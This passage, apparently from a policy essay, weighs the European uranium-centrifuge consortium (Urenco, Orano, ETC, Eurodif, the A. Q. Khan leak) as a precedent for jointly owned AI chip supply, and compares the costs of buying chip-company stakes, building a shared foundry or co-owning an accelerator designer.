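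France joined part of this arrangement in 2006, when its enrichment company, now called Orano, bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges for both Urenco and Orano. The two firms compete to sell enriched uranium, but they own ETC equally and both rely on it, so neither can use it against the other without hurting itself. European regulators approved the deal only after the firms agreed to measures that stop business secrets from passing between them through ETC.

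Even the United States has complied with conditions on this technology. Urenco also runs a plant in New Mexico, where a treaty limits the technology to peaceful purposes. The US Department of Energy concluded that it couldn't use uranium from the plant to make tritium for nuclear weapons, and began paying for an American centrifuge instead. The small suppliers didn't need a court to enforce the treaty, because the United States wanted to keep their cooperation and had another way to get the uranium. The United States might be less willing to comply if it urgently needed the forbidden use and had no alternative.

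Owning shares in a supplier is worth much less to a country that has no plant on its own territory. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% of Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company whose only plant was in France, and lent a billion dollars to build it. After the Iranian revolution, the French and Iranian governments quarrelled over the loan and the uranium. Iran got its money back in a settlement in 1991, but it never received any enriched uranium.

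Sharing a technology also spreads its secrets. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge project and took designs back to Pakistan. They became the basis of the country's nuclear weapons programme, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The centrifuge precedent is weaker for chips because a cluster needs new accelerators every year, whereas a centrifuge can run for decades, which leaves its maker little leverage after installation. Chip companies are also far more expensive. Even after Nvidia's market value fell to $3.6 trillion, a tenth of the company would cost $360 billion. The American government bought about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025, but Intel is worth much less than Nvidia and makes hardly any accelerators.

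Building a joint foundry would be cheaper, but it would make far more chips than the project needs. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2-nanometre plant producing 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At 60 large chips per wafer, two and a half days of output would supply a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The members would need other customers for the rest of the year, and the plant would still depend on Dutch and American machines. Buying into Rapidus might be more sensible, since Japan already carries most of the risk.

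A jointly owned chip designer seems the most realistic version. Designing an advanced accelerator costs perhaps a billion dollars, far less than the cluster, and the members could inspect every line of the code. In the example with two foundries, buyers who also owned the designer would get 67% of the value instead of 42%. But if the American government objected, it could still deny the company the design software or stop the foundries from making its chips.
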